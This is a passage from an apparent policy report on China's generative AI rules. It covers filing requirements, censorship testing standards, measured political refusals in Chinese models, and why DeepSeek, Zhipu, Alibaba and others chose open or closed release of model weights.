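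### Enforcement since 2023

Angela Zhang argues that China has chosen to regulate AI leniently. The state funds AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to restrain them, and American chip controls have given it even less. In her view, the Interim Measures mostly repeat existing law on copyright, privacy and competition without defining the duties precisely. She thinks their main effect is to signal to officials and judges that they should treat the industry leniently. She warns that this leniency could leave regulators unprepared for a serious accident.

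She published this argument less than a year after the rules took effect, so it was largely a forecast. Later filing counts support the part about how easy it is to enter the market. Eleven companies had completed algorithm filings by early September 2023. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 filed services at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals exclude applications that officials refused or companies abandoned.

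China has been lenient towards AI as an industry but stricter in enforcing controls on political content. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu) cites reports that specialised CAC teams audited models' answers to political questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the model developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved their blocking of political and pornographic material. In the first phase of a second campaign, in 2026, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026).

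China still has no general AI law, although the State Council announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing one. The planning commission said in July 2026 that it was speeding up the work. Meanwhile, agencies have added narrower rules. Rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services*. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that providers must assess such a service before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI remain the legal basis for filing more than three years after they took effect.

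### What the rules leave out

Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* covers services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that research, develop or use the technology without offering such services to the public there. A bank can therefore give its staff an internal chatbot, and a laboratory can train a model, without filing anything.

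The draft rules applied to anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI to serve the public, according to PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The final text dropped "develops" and, on PwC's reading, covers only those who serve the mainland public directly.

A company that only uploads a model's weights to Hugging Face is developing technology, and the file generates no text for the mainland public until someone runs it. Article 17 requires a security assessment and filing only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This is narrower than Pan and Xu's claim that the rules require government approval of all Chinese language models before release.

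Article 2 does not mention published weights and exempts them only by implication, so the CAC could try to interpret it differently. The exemption is also not evidence that the drafters wanted to protect open release. The public debate in 2023 was about whether the rules would cover internal business tools and research, and a clause that settled this question happened to exclude published weights too.

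The Interim Measures apply to a service regardless of where it is based. They cover a foreign company that lets the public in mainland China use a Chinese open model on its servers, and Article 20 allows the CAC to ask other agencies to block the service.

### Taking a service through filing

A company in China must file before launching a general chatbot, because such a service can influence public opinion. It will prepare its application using a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced guidance from February 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft the standard. It is formally a recommendation, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so applicants have good reason to follow it.

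The company samples each source of training data before collecting anything and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection it samples again, and then it filters what is left. The company also draws up a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and updates it every week.

Next the company writes test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Eight fall under the heading of socialist core values and range from inciting subversion to pornography. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest include copyright, privacy, insults to a person's reputation and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The main bank holds at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more on each political and discrimination risk, and the company has to refresh it every month. A second bank holds at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and a third holds at least 500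 it should answer.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the total | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
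| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model that refuses to discuss China fails, because the questions it should answer cover the country's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. The developer therefore has to teach the model acceptable answers as well as refusals.

The 90% pass mark applies to what the standard calls model-generated content, meaning the model's direct output before any other processing. An output filter that catches bad answers would therefore not help a company meet it. Although the duty to file falls on the service, part of the test measures the model itself, so a developer that wants to pass has to build political compliance into the weights.

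The Chengdu company must also screen what users type into its chatbot, publish a rule for suspending those who repeatedly enter forbidden content, and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. It has to give users a way to complain and let them keep their conversations out of future training.

The company then applies through the local cyberspace office, and the national CAC completes the filing. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to a brief GMT8 Press news item, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). After approval, the service must display the model's name and filing number. The company must repeat its safety assessment after every important update.

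### Building on someone else's model

A company might download Qwen or a DeepSeek model to save money, but it would still have to comply with the rules. They define a provider as whoever offers the service, including through an API, regardless of who trained the model. The original developer may not know the service exists. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the output as a producer of online content. A contract with users can divide some rights and duties, but it cannot transfer this responsibility to them.

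An app that directly calls an already filed model only has to register with the local cyberspace office, and 955 apps had done so by the end of October 2026. It is less clear whether a company that downloads and retrains the weights can do the same, since its model may no longer behave like the one the developer filed.

Chinese developers have a commercial reason to publish models with political training already in them, because a business customer in Shanghai that downloads the weights will want a model that can pass the licensing tests. A developer could prepare a second, uncensored version for foreigners, but it would have to train and maintain both and might have to explain the second one to officials. People abroad therefore tend to receive a model shaped partly by a licensing procedure that does not apply to them.

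### Political refusals in Chinese models

Pan and Xu measured how much political censorship users of Chinese models encounter. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put these questions to four Chinese and five non-Chinese models from 2023 and 2025, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. They then counted refusals, measured the length of replies, and checked their accuracy.

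When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM, from the company now called Zhipu, 10%. The non-Chinese models, from OpenAI and Meta's Llama family, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, against 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models that Pan and Xu checked. Baichuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the same range as the non-Chinese models. In one error, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons technology.

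Pan and Xu tried to rule out explanations other than censorship. If the Chinese models refused only because Chinese websites contain little about forbidden subjects, they should do much better in English. They refused somewhat less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. If the Chinese models were just less capable, they should also fail on harmless subjects, but their gap with foreign models narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions. ChatGLM, the least censored of the four, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu treat this as only suggestive, since the model's academic origins might also explain it, and they do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

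Pan and Xu's figures do not separate censorship in the weights from censorship by the hosted service, because they sent their questions through APIs. This bypasses most of the filters in consumer apps, but an API provider can also run filters. In manual tests, they saw censorship that clearly came from the service when Ernie Bot told users to change the subject and then erased the conversation. Measuring how much censorship remains without such filters would require running the downloaded weights on independent hardware.

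Censorship can also enter a model, including a foreign one, through its training data without any decision by the developer. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* tested models with a classifier that could tell sanitised Chinese text from other text 91% of the time, and found signs of bias in all of them. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature that used CulturaX, an open collection of training text, to investigate how Chinese media content gets into language models. A model can therefore repeat official positions even if nobody has trained it to refuse anything, though neither study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated Western models.

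Further training can undo much of what a developer has trained into a model's weights. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1. Its staff had identified about 300 topics that China censors, and the company retrained the model on about 40,000 prompts. Perplexity reported that the new model answered questions the original had avoided and that its reasoning was about as good as before. These results are good evidence that retraining can remove most of the refusals, but because Perplexity was testing its own product, they are weaker evidence that no bias remained.

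### Private copies

China's regulations fit the explanation that its existing controls make it unnecessary to stop downloads of model weights. Since 2023 the CAC has extended its filing requirements to AI that runs on phones and to companion chatbots, and has built a registration system for apps. None of these measures required developers to file a model merely because they had published its weights.

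The authorities have also enforced controls through intermediaries. In early 2023 they told Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their platforms. That summer Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Officials also acted against platforms where traders sold foreign ChatGPT accounts, including Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. Anyone who tried to turn an uncensored model into a popular app would meet the same obstacles.

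The strongest objection is that people don't need an app to use a model. A student in Wuhan can download an uncensored version of a Chinese model, disconnect from the internet and ask who Liu Xiaobo was without the CAC ever knowing. Each open release from a Chinese company lets people outside China make more of these versions.

Few people can afford to run the largest models, but the student does not need one. A model small enough for an ordinary computer can explain who a famous dissident was, though it will make more mistakes. Hardware costs limit private access to advanced capabilities much more than they limit access to forbidden facts.

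Surveillance is a better reply, because the student can read the answer alone, but anyone who posts it on a Chinese platform can again be censored. Article 4 also gives users of public AI services content duties. This fits the 2013 finding by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism of the government but suppressed posts that could lead to collective action, since a private conversation with a machine does not mobilise anyone. Censorship can also work by making information tedious to find, and downloading a retrained model is more tedious than opening an app.

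Regulators have begun to extend their controls to some offline uses. Under the safety standard, a company that puts a model on a device must have users activate it through official channels, and must check its output against keywords and keep logs that the device can upload when it reconnects. According to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a standards committee was also planning guidelines for "all-in-one machines", which are servers sold with a model already installed. These rules apply to businesses that sell products, so they don't cover a student who downloads a model and runs it independently.

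Nobody knows how many people in mainland China run uncensored models, so the size of the gap is also unknown. The explanation is convincing if the leadership mainly wants to prevent forbidden ideas from spreading widely, because it could then tolerate a few thousand private users. It is much less convincing for dangers that require only one user, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

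## DeepSeek and Zhipu: why start-ups chose open release

The 2023 rules left Chinese developers free to publish their weights or keep them private. In 2024 DeepSeek published its models, while Zhipu, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, kept its flagship closed and sold access to it. By the end of July 2025 both were releasing their best models under the MIT licence.

### DeepSeek and R1

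DeepSeek began as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, paid for the AI research with the fund's money, so DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy. The fund also already had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In May 2024 DeepSeek published a model called V2 and charged 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens, roughly a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices in response.

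Two months later Liang gave an interview to the Chinese outlet Waves, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. The interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had both started open and then closed, and asked whether DeepSeek would do the same. "We will not change to closed source," Liang said. He argued that secrecy keeps a company ahead only briefly, and that DeepSeek is protected instead by the expertise its team builds through its work, which nobody can download. He said that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing, that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and that openness earns the company respect. He called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one.

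This interview is better evidence of motive than most founders' accounts because Liang gave it six months before R1, when he could not have known that an open model would make the company famous. But he was also hiring young researchers, and talking about ideals helps attract them.

DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024 under a licence that limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, followed on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no such limits. DeepSeek also released smaller models that imitate R1's reasoning, built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. Meinhardt and colleagues think users liked R1 and V3 because the models were free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, even if they weren't the best at everything. Within about two weeks, DeepSeek's app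 had overtaken ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia had the largest one-day loss of market value in American history.

### Zhipu's change of course

Zhipu had tried to make money from its best model in the usual way, by charging a high price for it. Liang said in his interview that during the price war of May 2024, Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level product but kept prices high for the models that competed with DeepSeek's.

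Li Zixuan, Zhipu's director of product and generative AI strategy, later said that R1 had changed the minds of the company's leaders. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a November 2025 interview in which he said the lesson was that "you can be really famous for open sourcing your model" and still earn money from an API and partnerships. He compared this approach to making a cake bigger before taking a bite. He also said that Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

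Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, remembers "intense internal debates" at the start of 2025. In a January 2026 panel discussion, translated in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he said that DeepSeek's arrival had ended the contest over chatbots and that Zhipu decided to stake everything on coding. He was talking about products and did not mention licences. Open release suits a focus on coding, though, because programmers can test a downloadable model on their own work before paying for it. Zhipu published GLM-4.5, a model for reasoning, coding and using software tools, on 28 July 2025.

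Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, changed his position even more clearly. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes him saying in March 2024 that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to open it, and that laggards might do so "to stir things up". Moonshot released Kimi K2 as an open model in July 2025. A month later, Yang called open release a mixture of belief and tactics. He said it did nothing to improve the base model but could bring in customers, such as a legal start-up that trains its own specialised system on top of K2. Baidu also released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models.

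All three companies turned to open release about five or six months after R1, which is long enough to prepare a new model. Because their businesses differed, a shared official instruction could in principle explain the timing. No such instruction is on record from those months, and Li's account suggests they were responding to a competitor's success. But Li was speaking to a foreign outlet and had little reason to discuss politics.

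### Scarce chips

In October 2022 the United States stopped selling China the most powerful chips for training language models. Liang said in 2024 that the chip bans were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. According to a transcript that leaked in July, he told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power, which left it two years behind. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, as the investment newsletter by Linas points out, and the figure is one founder's estimate, given to investors he was asking for money to buy chips. Spending figures also suggest a large gap in computing power. Cheung and Wang cite a US congressional commission's finding that America's four largest technology companies spent at least 350 billion dollars on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than 40 billion.

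Chinese firms pay more for the chips they can get. During the four months of DeepSeek's second fundraising in 2026, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times what it costs in most countries. The Chinese outlet Zhidongxi took these prices from the American publication The Information. Huawei has allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang estimates that four Huawei chips match one Nvidia chip, which would make the allocation equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia chips.

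A developer needs chips for every answer its model gives, so a start-up whose model becomes popular may not have enough to serve all its customers. If it publishes the weights, cloud companies can serve the customers it would otherwise turn away. The start-up earns nothing directly from that traffic, but those customers learn to use its model instead of a rival's.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject chip scarcity as the main reason for open release. They report that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity and that older chips can handle ordinary requests. They argue that DeepSeek stopped accepting new users in January 2025 because it had failed to plan for a sudden rush. They also note that Alibaba, which has more chips than any other Chinese company, publishes the most models, while several start-ups short of chips first tried to stay closed.

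The point about who publishes is convincing. Zhipu was short of chips in 2024 and still kept its flagship closed, so scarcity did not determine whether it released the weights. The point about spare capacity is weaker. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen, said on the January 2026 panel that Chinese firms had few chips to spare and were using most of them for current work. Spare machines in another company's data centre are also useless to a start-up that can't afford to rent them. If the start-up publishes its weights, the company that owns the machines can run the model at its own expense.

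### The cost of training

Companies can give a model away more easily if it was cheap to make. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in Nature that training R1 had cost 294,000 dollars on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. This figure covers only the last stage, which turned the existing V3 into a reasoning model, and excludes V3 itself, salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about 200 million dollars for training a leading open model in 2026, so low cost is now a much weaker reason to release models openly.

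Chinese firms still seem to spend far less than American ones. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, whose company 01.AI builds models in Beijing, has put their training budgets at under 10% of those of the top American companies. Part of the saving comes from efficient design. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Part may come from distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models.

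Chinese developers also save money by building on one another's published work, as DeepSeek did with Qwen. Lee compares this to a study group in which everyone improves together. Sharing helps explain why the industry gains from openness, but it is a weaker explanation for why any one company publishes, because a company could download its rivals' models and keep its own closed.

### Foreign customers, recruits and chipmakers

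A better model can't solve the problem Li described in the American market. A bank in Chicago that uses a Chinese company's API sends its documents to that company, which must obey Chinese law. If the weights are open, the bank can run the model itself or pay an American cloud company to do so, without sending any data to China. This removes the bank's strongest objection, though it might still worry about political bias or hidden flaws in the weights. But the bank then pays somebody else, so Zhipu profits only if some of the people who discover its model this way later buy its API, a subscription or technical help.

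Fame helps with hiring too. Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad and that most were recent graduates or doctoral students. Such people can change jobs easily, and a company that publishes their work gives them a reputation of their own. A closed company can offer high pay, but it usually asks its researchers to keep their best ideas secret. Meinhardt and colleagues also found that researchers see open release as a way to gain credibility abroad.

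Tencent and Alibaba tried to invest in DeepSeek after it released R1. GZERO Media, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Liang hesitated because outside money might threaten the company's openness. He changed his mind in 2026, after chips became much more expensive and rivals such as Moonshot and Zhipu raised large sums.

Another motive is to help Huawei's chips compete with Nvidia's. Most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so a customer who switches to Huawei can expect programs to run slowly or fail. When a popular model is open, Huawei's engineers can run it on their own hardware, find the operations that slow it down and rewrite the underlying software. Customers who want that model then have less reason to insist on Nvidia. Liang told investors that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" Nvidia's advantage, though factories could not yet make enough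 of them.

DeepSeek would benefit from cheaper Chinese chips, but so would its competitors, and it could share its weights with Huawei privately. Helping Chinese chipmakers is therefore a better reason for the state to like open models than for a start-up to publish one. Liang may be an exception. According to ChinaTalk, he told investors that DeepSeek buys Huawei chips mainly to support Chinese hardware, since it can get "some noncompliant chips" elsewhere.

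### How an open model can earn more than a closed one

DeepSeek makes most of its money from businesses that pay for its API, but the MIT licence lets a company run R1 on its own servers without paying DeepSeek. In early 2025 DeepSeek calculated that a day of R1 traffic at full price would bring in 562,027 dollars, a profit of 545% on chip running costs of about 87,000 dollars. The income was theoretical, but the calculation shows how profitable a busy API can be even when anyone may offer the same model.

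Whether a start-up gains by publishing depends on how many customers it could win alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

- the start-up has chips to serve 10 trillion tokens a month, and has already paid for them and for the training;
- its closed API costs 1 dollar per million tokens, so each trillion tokens brings in 1 million dollars;
- few people know or trust the company, so they buy only 4 trillion tokens a month;
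- if it publishes the weights, total use of the model rises to 60 trillion tokens because other hosts offer it too;
- competition among hosts then lowers the price to 60 cents, and the start-up keeps 15% of the traffic.

The start-up earns 4 million dollars a month as a closed company and 5.4 million as an open one, selling 9 trillion tokens at the lower price. Publishing would reduce its earnings if it served less than about 11% of the traffic.

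Now suppose the company is already famous and customers want 20 trillion tokens a month from its closed API. It can serve only half that many, but it sells all its capacity at full price.

| | Unknown, closed | Unknown, open | Famous, closed | Famous, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total demand for the model (trillion tokens a month) | 4 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Tokens the start-up sells (trillion) | 4 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
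| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| Monthly revenue | $4 million | $5.4 million | $10 million | $6 million |

The famous company loses 40% of its revenue by publishing, even if it fills all its chips, so a chip shortage alone doesn't make openness pay. The shortage means the company gives up little when other hosts serve the extra demand, but it also limits how much the company can gain from being popular. Openness pays in this example because the closed product had too few buyers. Some developers have since tried to recover part of the lost income through licences that require large hosts to share their revenue.

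The example fits Yang's remark about laggards, and it fits Zhipu, which opened its flagship when DeepSeek had taken the attention. It also suggests that success could weaken the motive for open release. DeepSeek fits less well. It has been famous since January 2025, yet Liang told investors in 2026 that it would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Its risk policy of December 2026 has since added conditions. Foreign distrust may be part of the reason DeepSeek has stayed open, since fame does not make a Chinese API acceptable to an American bank. Liang's own convictions are probably another part, because he controlled the company and could act on them, which few founders can do.

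### What the state did, and when

Chinese officials had praised open source for years before R1. The national AI plan of 2017 presented it as a way to pool the work of universities, companies and government. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, promoted it abroad, along with the idea that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. These statements made open release respectable but did not require companies to publish their best models, and Zhipu kept its flagship closed while both documents were in force.

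| Date | The companies | The state |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | | The national AI plan endorses open source |
| October 2023 | | The Global AI Governance Initiative promotes open-source AI abroad |
| May–July 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V2, and Liang rules out closing; Zhipu's flagship is closed | |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3 | |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 | Premier Li Qiang invites Liang to a symposium |
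| March 2025 | Zhipu reportedly raises 257 million dollars | State-backed investors supply money to Zhipu; local agencies use DeepSeek |
| July 2025 | Moonshot publishes K2 and Zhipu publishes GLM-4.5 | The Global AI Governance Action Plan promotes open-source AI |
| August 2025 | | The "AI+" plan encourages credit for open-source work |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek completes its first outside financing | The national AI fund invests |
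| October–November 2026 | DeepSeek completes its second financing | State investors supply about 27% of the money |

Meinhardt and colleagues found that DeepSeek had succeeded with little or no direct state support. The premier invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting only after V3 had attracted attention. A Reuters report, carried by Fidelity as *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, describes a youthful Liang joining grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates to give his opinion on government policy. Liang had announced his policy of openness the previous July, so the meeting could not have caused it, but it may have influenced other companies. Zhipu's managers saw DeepSeek win fame abroad and recognition from the premier in the same month, and outsiders cannot tell how much each mattered to them.

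Officials and state scholars learned from DeepSeek's example, and official support became more specific afterwards. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan encouraged academic institutions to consider open-source contributions as well as publications when they judge researchers, but it gave companies no similar incentive. That year the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences devoted a special issue to the lessons of DeepSeek, and one article called for a national open-source system.

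The state had also helped in ways that did not depend on openness. It trained the engineers whom DeepSeek hired, paid for research and supported new data centres. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial governments give companies vouchers worth 20% to 50% of the cost of renting computing power for training. The vouchers make more models possible, but closed developers can use them too. Some cities now reward openness by supporting work with open-source communities. Meinhardt and colleagues describe this support as a growing practice, so it explains later releases better than R1.

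The timing is harder to establish for Zhipu. State entities were among its investors, and the March 2025 funding arrived between the releases of R1 and GLM-4.5, while the company was reconsidering its strategy. An investor could have encouraged the change to open release. But Li never mentioned such pressure, and the state's interest in Zhipu did not depend on open weights, since it invested while the company's best model was still closed.

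If the reports of travel restrictions on DeepSeek executives are accurate, officials limited the movements of staff while anyone could download the model. Liang had said that the company's lasting value lay in its people, and a security official who agreed would guard them before the model. The restrictions would also show that the state was willing to interfere with the company, which makes its tolerance of the downloads look more deliberate.

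Cheung and Wang conclude that Beijing's support for open weights is "a calculated strategy" against American chip controls. They make a good case that this describes official thinking by the summer of 2026, around the time of Xi's speech in Shanghai. But most of their evidence dates from that year, and they accept that companies had their own reasons. The order of events given by Kotasthane and colleagues fits the record better. The state had no known part in DeepSeek's breakthrough, saw how well the world received it, and then decided to support what companies were already doing. Of the four explanations, commercial choice under official tolerance best explains how these two start-ups came to release open weights, provided that "commercial" includes a rich founder's beliefs.

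### State investors in DeepSeek

Liang told the investors' meeting in 2026 that DeepSeek had to support itself because "the government won't give me a single cent", according to the translation in The Low Down, a business newsletter. The state was about to become a shareholder, and ChinaTalk advises against taking the remark literally, since he was probably trying to assure investors that the company would handle its money carefully.

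DeepSeek's first outside financing, completed in June 2026, raised about 51 billion yuan. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, translates a list of the main contributors, which includes 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent, 5 billion from the battery maker CATL and 1 billion from the National AI Industry Investment Fund. State money made up 2% of the total. Reports in late October put the second financing at 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly 16 billion dollars, with about 27% from state investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of these state investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

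Company records that became public in November name 31 partners in the investment vehicle for the second round. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, gives their shares of the vehicle:

| Investor | Kind of investor | Share of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Internet company | 9.57% |
| CATL, through three funds | Battery maker | 9.57% |
| China Mobile | State-owned telecoms operator | 7.65% |
| Citic Securities | State-backed broker | 7.65% |
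| Monolith | Venture capital firm | 7.17% |
| CPE Yuanfeng, Loyal Valley, Boyu, Shixiang | Investment firms | about 3.35% each |
| IDG Capital | Venture capital firm | 3.32% |
| China Telecom | State-owned telecoms operator | 2.87% |
| Meituan, Vivo, Midea | Delivery, phone and appliance companies | about 2.87% each |
| Gaorong, Legend Capital | Venture capital firms | about 2.87% each |
| NetEase | Games company | 2.39% |

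Smaller contributors include the travel company Ctrip, the carmaker Geely and the social network Xiaohongshu. Zhidongxi's summary also lists the state-owned chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker CXMT, the insurer China Life and the national AI fund, which put in another 1 billion yuan.

These shares overstate the investors' weight in DeepSeek itself. The vehicle owns 17.3% of the company, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) values at 615.5 billion yuan after the round. Tencent's part of the vehicle therefore amounts to about 1.7% of DeepSeek, and the state investors' 27% to less than 5%. The partners also have no votes (郑, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, 2026). The same rule applied to the first round, except that the national AI fund did not have to put its money into an entity that Liang controls. Its 1 billion yuan bought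 well under 1% of the company.

On paper, state investors cannot order DeepSeek to open or close a model, and they invested more than a year after R1's release. Their influence is more likely to come through what the company needs. China Mobile and China Telecom run clouds and have business customers DeepSeek wants to reach. DeepSeek has also reportedly hired Citic Securities to prepare a 2027 share listing in Shanghai, which will require Chinese regulators' approval. Liang would therefore find it harder to refuse a regulator's request about the next release than a shareholder's.

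## Alibaba and ByteDance: when large platforms keep models closed

Alibaba and ByteDance answer to the same regulators as DeepSeek and Zhipu, but they entered AI with customers, data centres and income that the start-ups lacked. ByteDance has always kept its main Doubao models closed. Alibaba released the weights of its strongest model in August 2026 but kept the next one closed in November.

### Alibaba's changes of policy

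Since 2023, Alibaba has published many Qwen models for anyone to download but sold its most capable ones, the Max models, only through an API. Qwen3.8-Max was the first exception, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. Webster calls that release a return to open Max weights, which is true only in the looser sense that Alibaba had published some earlier flagships outside the Max line.

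Alibaba's public statements suggested a simpler policy than the one it followed. In July 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, said the company had open-sourced Qwen models of every size and for every type of input, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). About two months later Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max, a closed model with a trillion parameters.

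| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Closed |
| Early 2026 | Qwen3.5, a family of eight models | Open |
| Spring 2026 | Strongest Qwen 3.6 model | Closed |
| By July 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Open, with a fee for some large businesses |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| December 2026 | Qwen4-35B-A3B, a small model | Open |

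Alibaba released Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 26 January 2026, letting businesses use it through the API and individuals try it, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Sets Sights on ChatGPT and Gemini With New AI Model* (2026). Four days later, the Chinese news site The Paper described a disagreement inside the company. As Cheung and Wang summarise it, the technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management cared more about API revenue.

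That comes from a single press report, but later coverage makes it more believable. CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) reports that in March Alibaba was trying to work out how open release affected its API sales. It also reports that Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, resigned that month along with several colleagues. Alibaba was also planning to split his team into separate units, which reduced his authority, so his exit was not necessarily a defeat for the engineers who wanted openness. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* lists the reorganisation, fights over resources and pressure to make money as likely causes. Chief executive Eddie Wu told staff that the company would keep its open-source strategy.

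Alibaba partly kept that promise. It still published models in what it called "developer-friendly sizes" but reserved the most capable ones for paying customers, according to the newsletter AI Central. In June it moved the Qwen developers into a new division that reports directly to Wu. DoNews's commentary *周靖人走下主舞台* (2026) argues that Alibaba's priority had shifted from building the best model to earning the most from one.

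Alibaba was keeping its weights closed in June, but on 19 July it announced that it would open Qwen 3.8, so commercial managers do not always prefer closed weights. Yicai Global attributes the change to market share, because other Chinese firms had won users with cheap open models. Alibaba's managers had also found a way to charge for downloaded weights, by copying a licence that Moonshot introduced in July.

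Staff at Moonshot, a start-up, disagreed along similar lines. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot technicians said in May that the researchers favoured open release because of what it let them build, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue of a closed model. Moonshot had less to lose than the large platforms by siding with its researchers.

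### What a cloud provider gains

Webster thinks business reasons best explain why Alibaba closed its strongest Qwen 3.6 model. Alibaba owns one of China's largest clouds, so it can serve many more users than a start-up, and it wants those users to buy other services. A retailer in Jakarta that builds its customer service on a closed Qwen model has to send its requests to Alibaba. It may then also store its records on Alibaba's cloud and rent computing power there for its website.

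Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a customer spends 100 dollars a month on the model and 300 on everything else. If Alibaba publishes the weights and the customer moves to Amazon's cloud, Alibaba may lose all 400 dollars, whereas a start-up that sells only the model would lose 100. But each new customer an open model brings to Alibaba's cloud is also worth 400 dollars. Openness can therefore cost a cloud provider more than a start-up, or earn it more, depending on where users run the model.

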